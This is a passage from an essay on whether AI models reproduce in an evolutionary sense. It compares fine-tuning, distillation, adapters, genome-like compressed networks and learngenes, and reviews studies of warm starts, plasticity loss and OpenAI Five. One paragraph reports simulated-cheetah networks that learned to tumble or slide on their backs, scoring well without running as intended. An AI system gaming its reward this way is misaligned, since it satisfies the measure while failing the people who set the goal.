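The philosopher of biology Jim Griesemer, as quoted by Godfrey-Smith, defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece that becomes the offspring, such as a seed. Material overlap means that offspring consist at first of parts of their parents, and are not just similar objects made from other matter. Developmental capacity means that offspring can't reproduce at first and acquire the ability as they develop. None of these conditions depends on how narrow the bottleneck is.

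Taken literally, the first requirement excludes every AI model, because copying a weight file writes the same numbers onto different hardware without transferring any of the original material. A sympathetic reader might substitute structure for matter and ask whether the successor starts with the parent's working parts. A fine-tuned copy meets this version of the requirement because it starts with all of the parent's weights, but a student model that starts with random weights does not. However well the student learns to imitate its teacher, it is a similar object made from different material, which is what Griesemer wanted to exclude. By this analogy, the modified copy is the offspring and the rebuilt model only resembles the parent, which is the opposite of what the bottleneck criterion implies.

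The student meets the second requirement better than the fine-tuned copy does. It starts with random weights and must train for a long time before anyone would want a successor from it. The fine-tuned copy could be a parent even before its training begins, since anyone can copy it again. A defender of Griesemer might answer that fine-tuning still counts as development, because it gives the copy the ability to pass on the skill that will set it apart. That answer doesn't work for an exact duplicate. None of the four procedures clearly meets both requirements, so the reversal depends on giving overlap more weight than development.

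Godfrey-Smith considers both requirements too narrow for evolutionary theory and offers retroviruses as a counterexample. A retrovirus such as HIV carries its genes as RNA. When it infects a cell, the cell acquires a DNA copy of those genes and later uses it to make new RNA and protein coats. Apart from some accidental recycling, nothing in the new virus was ever part of the old one. It is also a stretch to say that a virus develops. Yet small variations pass reliably from one virus to the next, and retroviruses evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the form of the offspring without supplying its matter.

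The philosopher Daniel Dennett tested this idea with an imaginary baby called Hal. Hal's parents, Herb and Alice, have their genomes sequenced. A program mixes the two sequences as sperm and egg would have, a laboratory builds DNA to match the result, and doctors place the DNA in a human egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal is the offspring of Herb and Alice, and compared the case to a retrovirus. A few weeks later, the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome. Godfrey-Smith called it "little Hal", but added that it had a formal parent and a material parent.

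Distillation could be formal reproduction of this kind, with the teacher as the formal parent. The comparison isn't exact, because Hal's DNA follows a complete specification, whereas a teacher's outputs specify the student's behavior but not its weights. But if Hal counts as offspring, a lack of shared material can't disqualify a student. The permissive view can therefore count both retrained and fine-tuned models as offspring.

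Prions show a limit to the case for counting modified copies as offspring. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type misfold. The first prion is responsible for the second's shape, but not for its existence or chemical sequence. Godfrey-Smith very much doubts that this is reproduction, because the supposed parent reshapes something that was already there. The boundary between reproduction and transformation can be unclear, as can the boundary between reproduction and growth in aspens.

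Some distillation is close to the prion case. In the last stage of making Instella-MoE, an existing model learned a skill from two teacher models. The teachers changed that model, but it would be odd to call them its parents. Fine-tuning also looks like transformation if we consider only the training. But a fine-tuned copy is a candidate for offspring because copying first turned one model into two. Training then supplies the variation. If a permissive account counts the fine-tuned copy as offspring, the reason should be the copying rather than the training.

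### How recent papers count

Researchers who study AI models as evolving populations must define offspring before they can write equations, and their definitions differ. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats each whole trained model as an organism. It counts training within a single run as development, and it counts fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training alike as reproduction. A descendant may inherit weights, an architecture, a training recipe or a dataset.

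In Dalla Riva's mathematical model, the chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to its fitness, for example

$$F(p_i) = C - \Delta_D(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ stands for the distinctions that model $i$ draws between different states of the world, $\Delta_D$ is the extra prediction error from missing distinctions that matter, and $C$ is a constant. A second rule gives the probability that a parent with one set of distinctions will have a descendant with another. Fine-tuning and retraining both come under this rule, so they can differ only in how accurately descendants tend to inherit the parent's distinctions, whereas the bottleneck criterion treats them as different kinds of event. Dalla Riva offers this as a framework for controlled experiments with very small models, and doesn't claim that the commercial market meets its assumptions.

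In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count running instances as individuals. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model consists of several individuals. Offspring are the instances that continue into the next cycle of training and deployment. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), dated two days later, instead matches biological offspring with "modified models or agents". In its model of self-directed improvement, an agent generates several variants of itself in each generation and keeps the best.

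These counts can be far apart. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 instances of a model, each using one unit of computing power. Its engineers try 40 modified versions and release the best five as fine-tuned models. They also train one new model from scratch on the old data. In the next cycle, the company runs 3,000 instances.

| What counts as offspring | Number in the example |
|---|---|
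| Models that pass the bottleneck criterion | At most 1 |
| Labelled derivatives, as in the trees of Laufer and colleagues | 5 |
| Fine-tuned, distilled or next-generation models, as in Dalla Riva | 6 |
| Modified models, as in the companion paper by Lo and Zhao | 40 |
| Running instances, as in the coevolution paper by Lo and Zhao | 3,000, or three for each original instance |

The choice of individual can also change what a theory predicts. Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour instances that spend some of their resources on helping people. Helping reduces the number of offspring in normal times, but people may restore helpful instances after a failure that hits a whole lineage. Suppose that such a failure occurs in 2 per cent of cycles, that helping costs an instance 10 per cent of its normal offspring, that people restore only the helpful instances, and that no instance can recover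 without people. If each instance acts independently, the best share of helpers for a lineage's long-run growth is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} = \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 20\%$$

where $p$ is the chance of failure and $c$ is the cost of helping. The helpers carry the lineage through failures, while the others multiply faster in between.

If the whole lineage instead acts as one individual, it either helps or doesn't in each cycle. If it sometimes doesn't help, a failure will eventually occur during one of those cycles and leave no instances, so the best policy is to help in every cycle. The favoured share of helping rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, with the same burdens and risks. Lo and Zhao note that whether instances act independently depends on what counts as an individual.

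### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

These models assume that descendants resemble their parents. Laufer and colleagues looked for this resemblance in their Hugging Face data, using the text that accompanies each model as a stand-in for DNA. The text includes labels for licence, languages and task, and often a model card describing the model. They turned the labels into a profile of terms, gave more weight to terms that few models use, and measured how much the profiles overlapped. They then repeated the comparison with the model cards. For this part of the study they followed only fine-tuning, and left out quantised versions because those seldom have derivatives.

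Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs of models, and relatives tended to be less alike the more generations separated them. This resemblance is heredity in the weak sense that evolutionary theory needs. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent. If mutations were random, we would expect the opposite, since a child is one set of changes away from its parent and two sets away from its sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction.

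The licence changed between parent and child in about 15 per cent of roughly 320,000 pairs of models. The direction of 84 per cent of these changes fitted a single ranking of the twenty most common licences. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, even where this may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. A child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested they were generated automatically.

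This evidence for the permissive view is weaker than the numbers make it look. A licence isn't something a model learned, and siblings may look alike partly because the same software filled in their forms. The small trees that Ogawa and colleagues built are better evidence about learned traits, because their method used the models' predictions. The drift on Hugging Face also differs from the spread of quirks among strawberries, because it comes from changes that developers make between parent and child. It would happen even if every model had the same number of descendants, so it isn't evidence of natural selection.

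### Are copies too cheap to count?

A defender of the bottleneck can reply that the permissive view makes offspring trivial to produce. A short script could make ten thousand backups of a weight file overnight. If duplicates are separate individuals, those backups would sharply raise the model's fitness, but we would have learned nothing about the model or its future. Counting running instances has a similar weakness, because the total may mainly reflect how much hardware somebody bought. If only rebuilt models count, each offspring at least marks a point where the design could have changed.

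Ease of copying can't be the whole objection, since bacteria also reproduce easily. Counting the backups is a problem because their number depends on the company's storage habits and has little to do with what the model is like. Godfrey-Smith uses $S$ for the extent to which differences in reproductive success depend on the reproducers' own characteristics. When $S$ is very low, some types become more common than others by something close to luck. A permissive biologist can therefore accept the ten thousand backups as offspring and still explain why counting them predicts so little.

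Counting a model's grandchildren rather than its children also removes much of the padding from the count. Laufer and colleagues report that only two of the eighteen models derived directly from Granite 3.1 had derivatives of their own, and both were fine-tuned versions. The thirteen quantised versions had none, so they would get no weight even without a rule about bottlenecks.

Ryan would go further and stop treating fitness as a count of offspring. The alternative, from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, is to measure how much of the world a lineage occupies over space and time, whether by reproducing, expanding or lasting. The equivalent for AI models might be their share of the world's computing power, which is close to what Lo and Zhao track. Easily made copies wouldn't inflate this measure, since idle backups use almost no computing power. But it works equally well whether every derivative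 of Granite 3.1 is a new model or all of them are parts of one, so it can't be used to decide which of them are new.

The defender has a better argument, based on the difference between minimal and paradigm populations. Godfrey-Smith himself counts a narrow bottleneck among the marks of populations that can evolve complex new designs. If retraining from random weights can produce models that no practical chain of fine-tuning would reach, rebuilt models would be the offspring that matter most for long-run change, even though fine-tuned copies also vary, inherit and compete. A permissive biologist could agree with all of that and still see no reason to reserve the word "reproduction" for rebuilt models.

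## How narrow the passage between models is

The strict criterion requires both a narrow stage and a fresh start. In animals the two come together, because an organism reduced to a single cell can only continue by building a new body. AI models can have either one without the other. A developer can attach a tiny file to a finished model and leave its weights unchanged, or train a new model from random weights on an enormous amount of text that the old model wrote.

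| | Rebuilds every weight | Starts from the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Little passes | A short description that regrows a whole network | A small adapter added to fixed weights |
| Much passes | Distillation on a huge corpus | Full fine-tuning |

Only the top left cell meets both conditions. Distillation on a huge corpus has a fresh start but no narrow stage, so it does not meet the criterion on a strict reading. The defender passed it only by counting weights rather than data.

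### File sizes

The human genome is the standard example of a narrow inheritance. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts it at about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* gives a similar figure and compares it to an old compact disc.

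Adapters can be far smaller. The method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a matrix of trained weights $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter contains $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the original. A later variant trains only the 256 numbers in a 16 by 16 block for the same matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes that variant, then presents a method that can work with a single trained number.

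In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a student model began with 0.6 billion random weights and was distilled from its teacher using about 2 billion tokens that the teacher had generated. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so the corpus occupies about 4 gigabytes uncompressed. The student's weights, at 16 bits each, occupy 1.2 gigabytes. Distillation, the procedure with the clearest fresh start, therefore sends the successor more than three times as much data as copying the weights file would.

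Adapters raise the opposite problem, because distillation can pass through a very narrow passage without rebuilding anything. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter was trained on only 100 problems to match a teacher that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The adapter reached the teacher's accuracy on two mathematics tests with 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base model. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), cites similar evidence that in reinforcement learning, adapters of minimal rank perform about as well as updates to every weight. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

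An adapter is useless without its base model, though, so it is narrow only if we treat the base model as part of the surroundings. Genomes offer some precedent for that, since a genome is useless without a cell to read it. But the base model contains nearly all of the successor's finished structure, and the fresh-start condition is meant to exclude such cases. Without that condition, adding one number to a finished model would count as the narrowest bottleneck.

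### What the teacher adds

File size can be a poor guide to how much a corpus reveals about the teacher. By one measure, the 4-gigabyte figure is far too low, because the student in that experiment learned to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Storing 150,000 probabilities at each of 2 billion positions would take about 600 terabytes. But the teacher that produced them is only 1.2 gigabytes, and someone with its weights, the sampling program and the starting value of the random-number generator could in principle reproduce the whole corpus, probabilities included. The corpus could therefore be compressed to little more than the size of the teacher.

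The information that the student gains from the teacher can be smaller still, because much of any generated text is a record of chance. Suppose that only two words can follow "the cat sat on the". The teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "rug" 0.4, while the student gives each 0.5. Using the student's probabilities, it takes one bit to record which word came up. But the student was nearly right already, and the teacher's correction is worth much less:

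$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, used this quantity, the relative entropy, to measure how short a description of a trained student can be. At each training step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from its own probabilities. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, by a rule that makes the accepted batches look like the teacher's own output. The student trains on the accepted batch, and the sender records only its number. A receiver with the same initial student and the same random-number generator can reproduce each batch from its number and repeat the training, without ever having the teacher. The length of the record is roughly

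$$L \approx \sum_t D(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

where $Q_t$ is the teacher at step $t$, $P_t$ is the student, and $D$ is the relative entropy between them for that batch.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on text and images, using students with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens. The record of a student's training needed a tenth to a hundredth as many bits per token as recording the data itself. In full, it took less than 50 megabytes, or under four bits per weight, while a record of the exact training data took more than 400 megabytes, the size of the weights at 32 bits each. So a student can train on a corpus larger than itself and still need only a modest amount of information from its teacher.

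These figures probably understate the length of the record that ordinary distillation would need. The teacher in the experiments kept learning and stayed only slightly ahead of the student, which kept their disagreements small. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives reasons to expect a longer record when the teacher is fixed, as Lu and Liu's was. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the record's length without sending one, because finding suitable batches can take impossibly long.

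Even so, the distinction helps the defender. Distillation belongs in the wide row of the table when measured by file size, but it can move into the narrow row when measured by information about the teacher. Full fine-tuning stays in the wide row on both measures, since the copy begins with everything the parent has. The bottleneck and the fresh start then go together in models much as they do in animals. The number of weights is a poor measure of information here. Qiu and colleagues found that larger students needed shorter records than smaller ones at the same level of performance, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold.

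A small student's size limits how much it can keep, but it doesn't narrow the channel from the teacher. A student with a tenth of the teacher's weights can train on the same 4 gigabytes of text as a full-sized one. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) measures transferred knowledge by the task-relevant information that teacher and student share, and notes that a student's limited capacity can hinder distillation even when the teacher has useful information. A small student is still small at the end of training, so it is more like a small adult than an egg, which is small at the start of life. It becomes a true bottleneck only if it later teaches a larger model that has no other source.

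### Networks that regrow from a short description

The top left cell of the table has its own line of experiments, which began with a puzzle about brains. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out that a small roundworm's genome has room to list all its neural connections. A table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human cortex would need at least $10^{15}$ bits, which they put at five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome holds. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, while a conservative figure in *Lost in translation*, $10^{14}$ bits for the whole brain, makes it about four. On any of these estimates, the human genome is too small to list the connections, so it must contain rules for making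 them. Yet many animals can do complicated things at birth or soon after.

Shuvaev and colleagues imitated this with two kinds of network. The p-network, named for the phenotype, performs the task. The g-network, named for the genome, is much smaller and generates the p-network's weights. In the simplest version, each neuron in the p-network has a label of ten binary digits. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair fills in a layer, and each layer has its own g-network.

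The researchers trained the p-network for a short time, adjusted the g-networks to approximate the resulting weights, and then replaced the p-network's weights with those the g-networks produced. They repeated this cycle 500 times. In the table, "before training" refers to a p-network with weights generated by its g-networks and no further training. The last column shows an ordinary network of the same design after full training. Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task.

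| Task | Weights in the p-network | Numbers in the g-networks | Compression | Accuracy before training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy before training fell to chance, so the g-networks had captured both the weights' typical values and their arrangement. On the photographs, the regrown networks started with higher accuracy than random ones, but further training improved them no faster than random networks that had reached the same accuracy. For a video game, a network regrown after compression of about 3,500-fold played almost as well from its first game as a fully trained one.

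The most useful experiment for the bottleneck debate rewarded a simulated cheetah for running fast. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, which scored well but was not what anyone intended. Networks regrown from a 4.9-fold compression ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the regrown networks did badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts. Direct copies of the uncompressed network took much longer because they had to unlearn their odd gaits. The regrown networks, which combined a fresh start with a narrow inheritance, did better than both the random networks, which inherited nothing, and the direct copies, which inherited everything. This suggests that narrowness itself is useful. The evidence is slight, since the cheetah's network had only 6,092 weights and repeated rounds of training and regrowth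 may have contributed to the result.

Compression didn't always keep what the next task needed. G-networks trained on digits didn't help with pictures of clothes, and if anything slowed learning. G-networks trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying the full set of weights did, while passing on 92 times fewer values.

Regrowing a network from a g-network rebuilds every weight, but none of the new weights is random, and the network can do its job immediately. A fresh start therefore doesn't have to mean random initialisation. It seems fair to count the g-network as meeting both conditions, because it contains rules for producing the weights and, at 1,973 numbers, is far too short to contain the weights themselves. A strict defender might object that the researchers fitted the g-networks to weights that had already learned the task, which Shuvaev and colleagues themselves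 compare to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. But that objection is about where the description came from, not what it contains. The 1,791-byte program from which a small model in *Self-Replicating Language Models* trains its offspring also meets both conditions.

The method can also rebuild only part of a network. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, made networks out of repeated modules and used a g-network only for the links from each module to the next. With 80 neurons per module, every new link adds 6,400 weights if developers train it directly. The g-network stayed almost the same size however many modules it connected. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage to their links better if a g-network had generated those links.

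### Learngenes

Other researchers use the language of genes for something less like a genome. In *Learngene*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed condensing the knowledge a large "ancestry" model accumulates into a compact part, the learngene, which "descendant" models inherit. Their learngene consists of layers taken from the ancestor, to which they add randomly initialised layers, so only some of the descendant's layers start fresh.

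Feng, Wang and Geng evolved learngenes over 250 generations in *Transferring Core Knowledge via Learngenes* (2024). In each generation, they trained a population of image classifiers, extracted a learngene from each, altered it at random, and tested how well a new network learned with it. Learngenes that won small tournaments could pass to later generations. The final learngenes made up about 20 per cent of a network's weights and improved accuracy by 12 and 16 per cent on two image collections, compared with learning from scratch. An earlier study, *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023), reports that agents with inherited learngenes showed instinctive behaviour before any update to their weights.

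How much a learngene rebuilds depends on the design. In *Learngene Search Across Multiple Datasets for Building Variable-Sized Models*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took five layers, with 36.11 million weights, from a larger image model and made successors with 5 to 13 layers by repeating some of them. The five-layer successor has the same number of weights and consists entirely of inherited parts, so before its own training it resembles a fragment of splurge-weed far more than a spore.

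*Breaking the Scale Barrier* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to start a new model from something like a summary of another model's weights. The researchers apply the mathematical transform behind JPEG image compression to the weights, which separates broad patterns from fine detail. In their tests, fine-tuning changed the detail heavily but left the broad patterns almost unchanged. They keep the broad patterns, trim or pad them to fit a model of another size, and convert them back into weights. In one set of tests, they passed 3.2 million numbers to models with between 7.9 and 22.2 million weights. After ten passes through the training images, the largest reached 75.4 per cent accuracy, against 55.5 per cent from a random start.

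Shen and colleagues also report that ten passes can match or beat the usual 150. That holds for their smallest models. Inheritance gave the 22.2-million-weight model a quick start, but it finished slightly below the 77.6 per cent it reached after ordinary pre-training. Preparing the refined learngene also took 150 passes, so developers save training only if they make several successors.

### What has to be narrow

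A single-cell stage is narrow in the number of founding cells and in how much information it carries about the parent's body, but not in genetic information. A fertilised egg is only one cell, but it has as much genetic information as almost any cell in the adult. A splurge-weed fragment with a thousand identical cells has a thousand copies of the same genome, so it has hardly more genetic information than a single spore. The fragment does contain some of the parent's finished branches, which the spore has to grow for itself.

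A founding unit here is something that can give rise to a whole successor. A cell can do that but one weight out of a billion can't, so the comparison between weights and founding cells in the defender's table fails. The nearest equivalent of the cell is the complete weight file. An exact copy and a fine-tuned copy each come from one such file, which is as narrow as the passage can be. The defender therefore can't rule out fine-tuning by counting founding units.

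A defender of the narrowness criterion does better to measure how much information about the parent's finished structure passes to the new model. But this makes narrowness hard to distinguish from a fresh start, because a passage that carries little of that structure leaves most of it to be rebuilt. Degrees of narrowness still matter, since they distinguish a g-network from a learngene that passes on whole layers. But it is mostly the fresh start that separates retraining from fine-tuning.

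### Whether a model has competing parts

Another reason to care about founding units is Dawkins's argument that a single-cell start gives the cells of a body a common interest. The argument applies only where parts can multiply at each other's expense, which the weights in an ordinary network can't do.

Some networks do contain copied parts. Hamidi and colleagues enlarged their networks by duplicating a trained module whenever the task became harder. Each copy handled the new level of difficulty while the older modules kept handling theirs, so the copies did not compete.

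Shi and colleagues came closer to real competition. They began with a trained image model and gave each layer a duplicate with the same starting weights. The originals stayed frozen while the duplicates learned from new datasets, and a small switching component chose between original and duplicate in each layer. Originals that served more than half of the datasets became the learngene, and some appear several times in a successor. This involves variation, selection and unequal copying inside one model. But the duplicates never entered a successor, however often the switch chose them. The originals could enter one only by being useful for many tasks, so a layer could not spread by harming the model.

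Winning learngenes did spread in the tournaments that Feng and colleagues held, but the competing learngenes were in separate networks. A learngene won by improving the network that carried it, much as a gene in Dawkins's account benefits by helping the body.

None of these networks has an internal conflict that a bottleneck could prevent, so Dawkins's argument still gives no reason to require a bottleneck. That could change if developers built systems whose modules copied themselves according to how often other modules called them. A module might then spread by being called when it wasn't useful, and a successor assembled from several such systems would be like a plant with mixed cell lines.

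The argument already has some force if the individual is a company's whole fleet of running copies, since copies can multiply at different rates and different versions in the same fleet could compete. The company can avoid this by starting every copy from one weight file, and a fine-tuned file works as well for this as one trained from scratch.

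## What a fresh start frees a model from

If the fresh start is what separates a retrained model from a fine-tuned copy, it should make a practical difference. Dawkins's comparison with the jet engine suggests that a model developers only ever modify should run into limits that a rebuilt successor can pass, and should keep leftovers from its past that the successor lacks. Machine-learning researchers have tested both ideas, mostly for reasons of cost and safety.

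### Ten months of surgery

The best-documented case is from 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI trained a network called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how the game's publisher kept changing the rules and the engineers kept changing what the network could observe and do. Training again from random weights after each change would have taken too long, so the engineers altered the trained network and continued training it. They called this surgery and did it more than twenty times.

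Each operation was meant to produce a new network that played as well as the old one. To add neurons to a layer, for example, the engineers gave the new neurons random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The next layer then computed

$$\hat{z} = W_2\,y + 0 \cdot y_{\text{new}} = W_2\,y = z$$

where $y$ is the output of the old neurons, $y_{\text{new}}$ is the output of the new ones, and $z$ is what the next layer computed before the operation. The network's play stayed the same at first, and further training could move the zeros. Surgery could make large changes. One operation in August 2018 doubled the size of the network's main layer and took the model from about 44 million weights to 157 million. (The zero trick doesn't work for that kind of layer, so the engineers used very small random values.)

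Removing parts of the network was harder, because deleting weights usually changes how it plays. The engineers left some obsolete inputs connected and fed them constant values. An abandoned experiment also left behind 128 learned numbers that no longer depended on anything in the game. Berner and colleagues call them vestigial and had expected them to be harmless, since other adjustable constants in the same layer could have the same effect. But when a team member replaced the 128 numbers with zeros, the model won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version, an improvement that training had not produced.

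OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights, using the final architecture and the final version of the game.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Computing used to update the weights, in petaflop/s-days | About 770 by the championship match | About 150 |
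| Surgeries | More than twenty | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98 per cent of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in one day at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it, whereas the altered model had levelled off at a lower level of performance.

Rerun's win is weaker support for the redesign argument than it looks. The two networks had the same architecture, so Rerun can't have won because of a structure that surgery couldn't produce. Rerun also had advantages besides its random start. It trained on the right version of the game from the first day, while much of OpenAI Five's computing went into outdated versions, and its engineers used settings they had learned from the first run. A fairer test would have given the old network another 150 petaflop/s-days under Rerun's conditions,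 but Berner and colleagues don't report one.

The fresh start also caused a problem. Rerun could use from the beginning every item that the engineers had gradually added to OpenAI Five's game. One of these, a powerful sword called Divine Rapier that enemies can pick up when its owner dies, could start a decline in Rerun's play. Progress continued when the engineers banned the sword. OpenAI Five had encountered it only after months of training, which may be why it didn't harm that model's play. Fresh starts are slow as well. Berner and colleagues roughly estimate that restarting after each of the twenty or so major surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

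### Warm starts and worn networks

Ash and Adams (2019) ran a much simpler comparison in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained one image classifier from random weights on a full collection of photographs, and another on half the collection until it stopped improving, then on all of it. The second classifier had a warm start, meaning its later training began from weights already trained on related data.

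Both classifiers fitted their training photographs equally well, but the warm-started one did worse on photographs it had not seen. On a collection with ten categories, the warm-started classifier scored 74.4 per cent and the randomly started one scored 78.0. With a hundred categories, the scores were 35.0 and 41.4. On pictures of house numbers, an easier task, the two scored almost the same. Even a few passes through the first half of the photographs caused some of the damage.

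Ash and Adams found training settings that closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as starting from random weights. The final weights also bore little relation to the warm start, so the later training had largely erased the earlier training. A modified copy could match a rebuilt model here, but only by losing most of what it had kept from the original.

A network that has trained for a long time, especially on data that keeps changing, can become worse at learning anything new. This related problem, called loss of plasticity, differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated severe loss of plasticity over thousands of image tasks in sequence. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports that a 2024 follow-up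 by Dohare and colleagues found that smaller networks lose plasticity sooner. The defender of the bottleneck could argue that a long chain of modifications would eventually fail because each round of training leaves the network a little less able to learn from the next, and that random weights restore the ability.

### What happens in language models

Most of that evidence came from small networks that classify images. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents tokens. They trained each model on English, then Chinese, French and five other languages, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

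Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, and the larger models took longer to reach that point. The researchers fitted the relationship

$$T \approx 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins, and $P$ is the number of weights in the model. For a billion weights, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size less than doubles the amount of training before the decline. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of task aren't the only cause.

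The extrapolation to a billion weights roughly fits an earlier result. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a billion-weight model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on more tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. The researchers traced the drop to trained weights becoming more sensitive to any change.

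These studies compare a heavily trained model with a less heavily trained one, so neither shows that random weights would have been a better starting point. Other experiments suggest that random weights would usually be much worse. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a task that required it to look more and more steps ahead. Starting from weights that had seen about 2 billion tokens of text, the model reached eight steps with about an eighth of the computing it needed from random weights. With 210 billion tokens of earlier training, it learned faster still and reached 57 steps, while the less-trained versions reached only 27 on the same computing budget. These results are consistent with the work on plasticity, because the formula above predicts that a model of that size would decline at roughly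 2 trillion tokens.

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found a similar advantage in a more practical setting. A model trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese scored 11.7 on a set of Portuguese tests. A model with the same architecture that had first trained on a trillion tokens, mostly English, scored 27.1 after further training on Portuguese. The comparison is uneven because the second model had far more training in total, but a developer who can download the English model for free doesn't have to pay for its earlier training.

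So a trained model starts well ahead of a random one but may improve more slowly. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the trade-off in more than 450 training runs. In their formula, the penalty on new text after two stages of training is

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + E$$

Here $D_1$ is the number of tokens in the first stage, $D_2$ is the number in the second, and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage shrinks the factor $D_1^{-\alpha_1}$, which gives the second stage a better start. It also weakens the exponent on $D_2$, so each additional token in the second stage helps less.

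Some algebra shows where the balance tips. With $D_2$ fixed, raising $D_1$ lowers the penalty only while

$$\log D_2 < \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_3}$$

If the second stage is longer than that, a base model with less training ends up better. Liew and Kato use their formula to advise developers when to start from scratch, though they caution that it has limits at extremely large numbers of tokens. In the dispute about reproduction, then, the benefit of a fresh start depends on how much training will follow. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples is doing far too little training for random weights to produce a better model, whereas a company planning to train on several trillion more tokens might be doing enough.

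### Growing and partly resetting a network

Developers also have options between keeping every weight and discarding them all. Ash and Adams proposed one, which they called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they changed every weight $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \lambda\theta + \text{noise}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while setting it to 0 leaves only random values. In between, the network keeps a faded version of its old weights. This closed the accuracy gap and still saved training time. More shrinking tended to improve accuracy, and it also made training take longer.

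Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, adapted the method to make language models larger. They shrank the old weights to 40 per cent of their values, placed them in a bigger network padded with zeros, and added noise throughout. In tests on models with up to 1.2 billion weights, the grown models learned faster than models trained from scratch. They also did better than models grown by an older method that preserves the original network's outputs.

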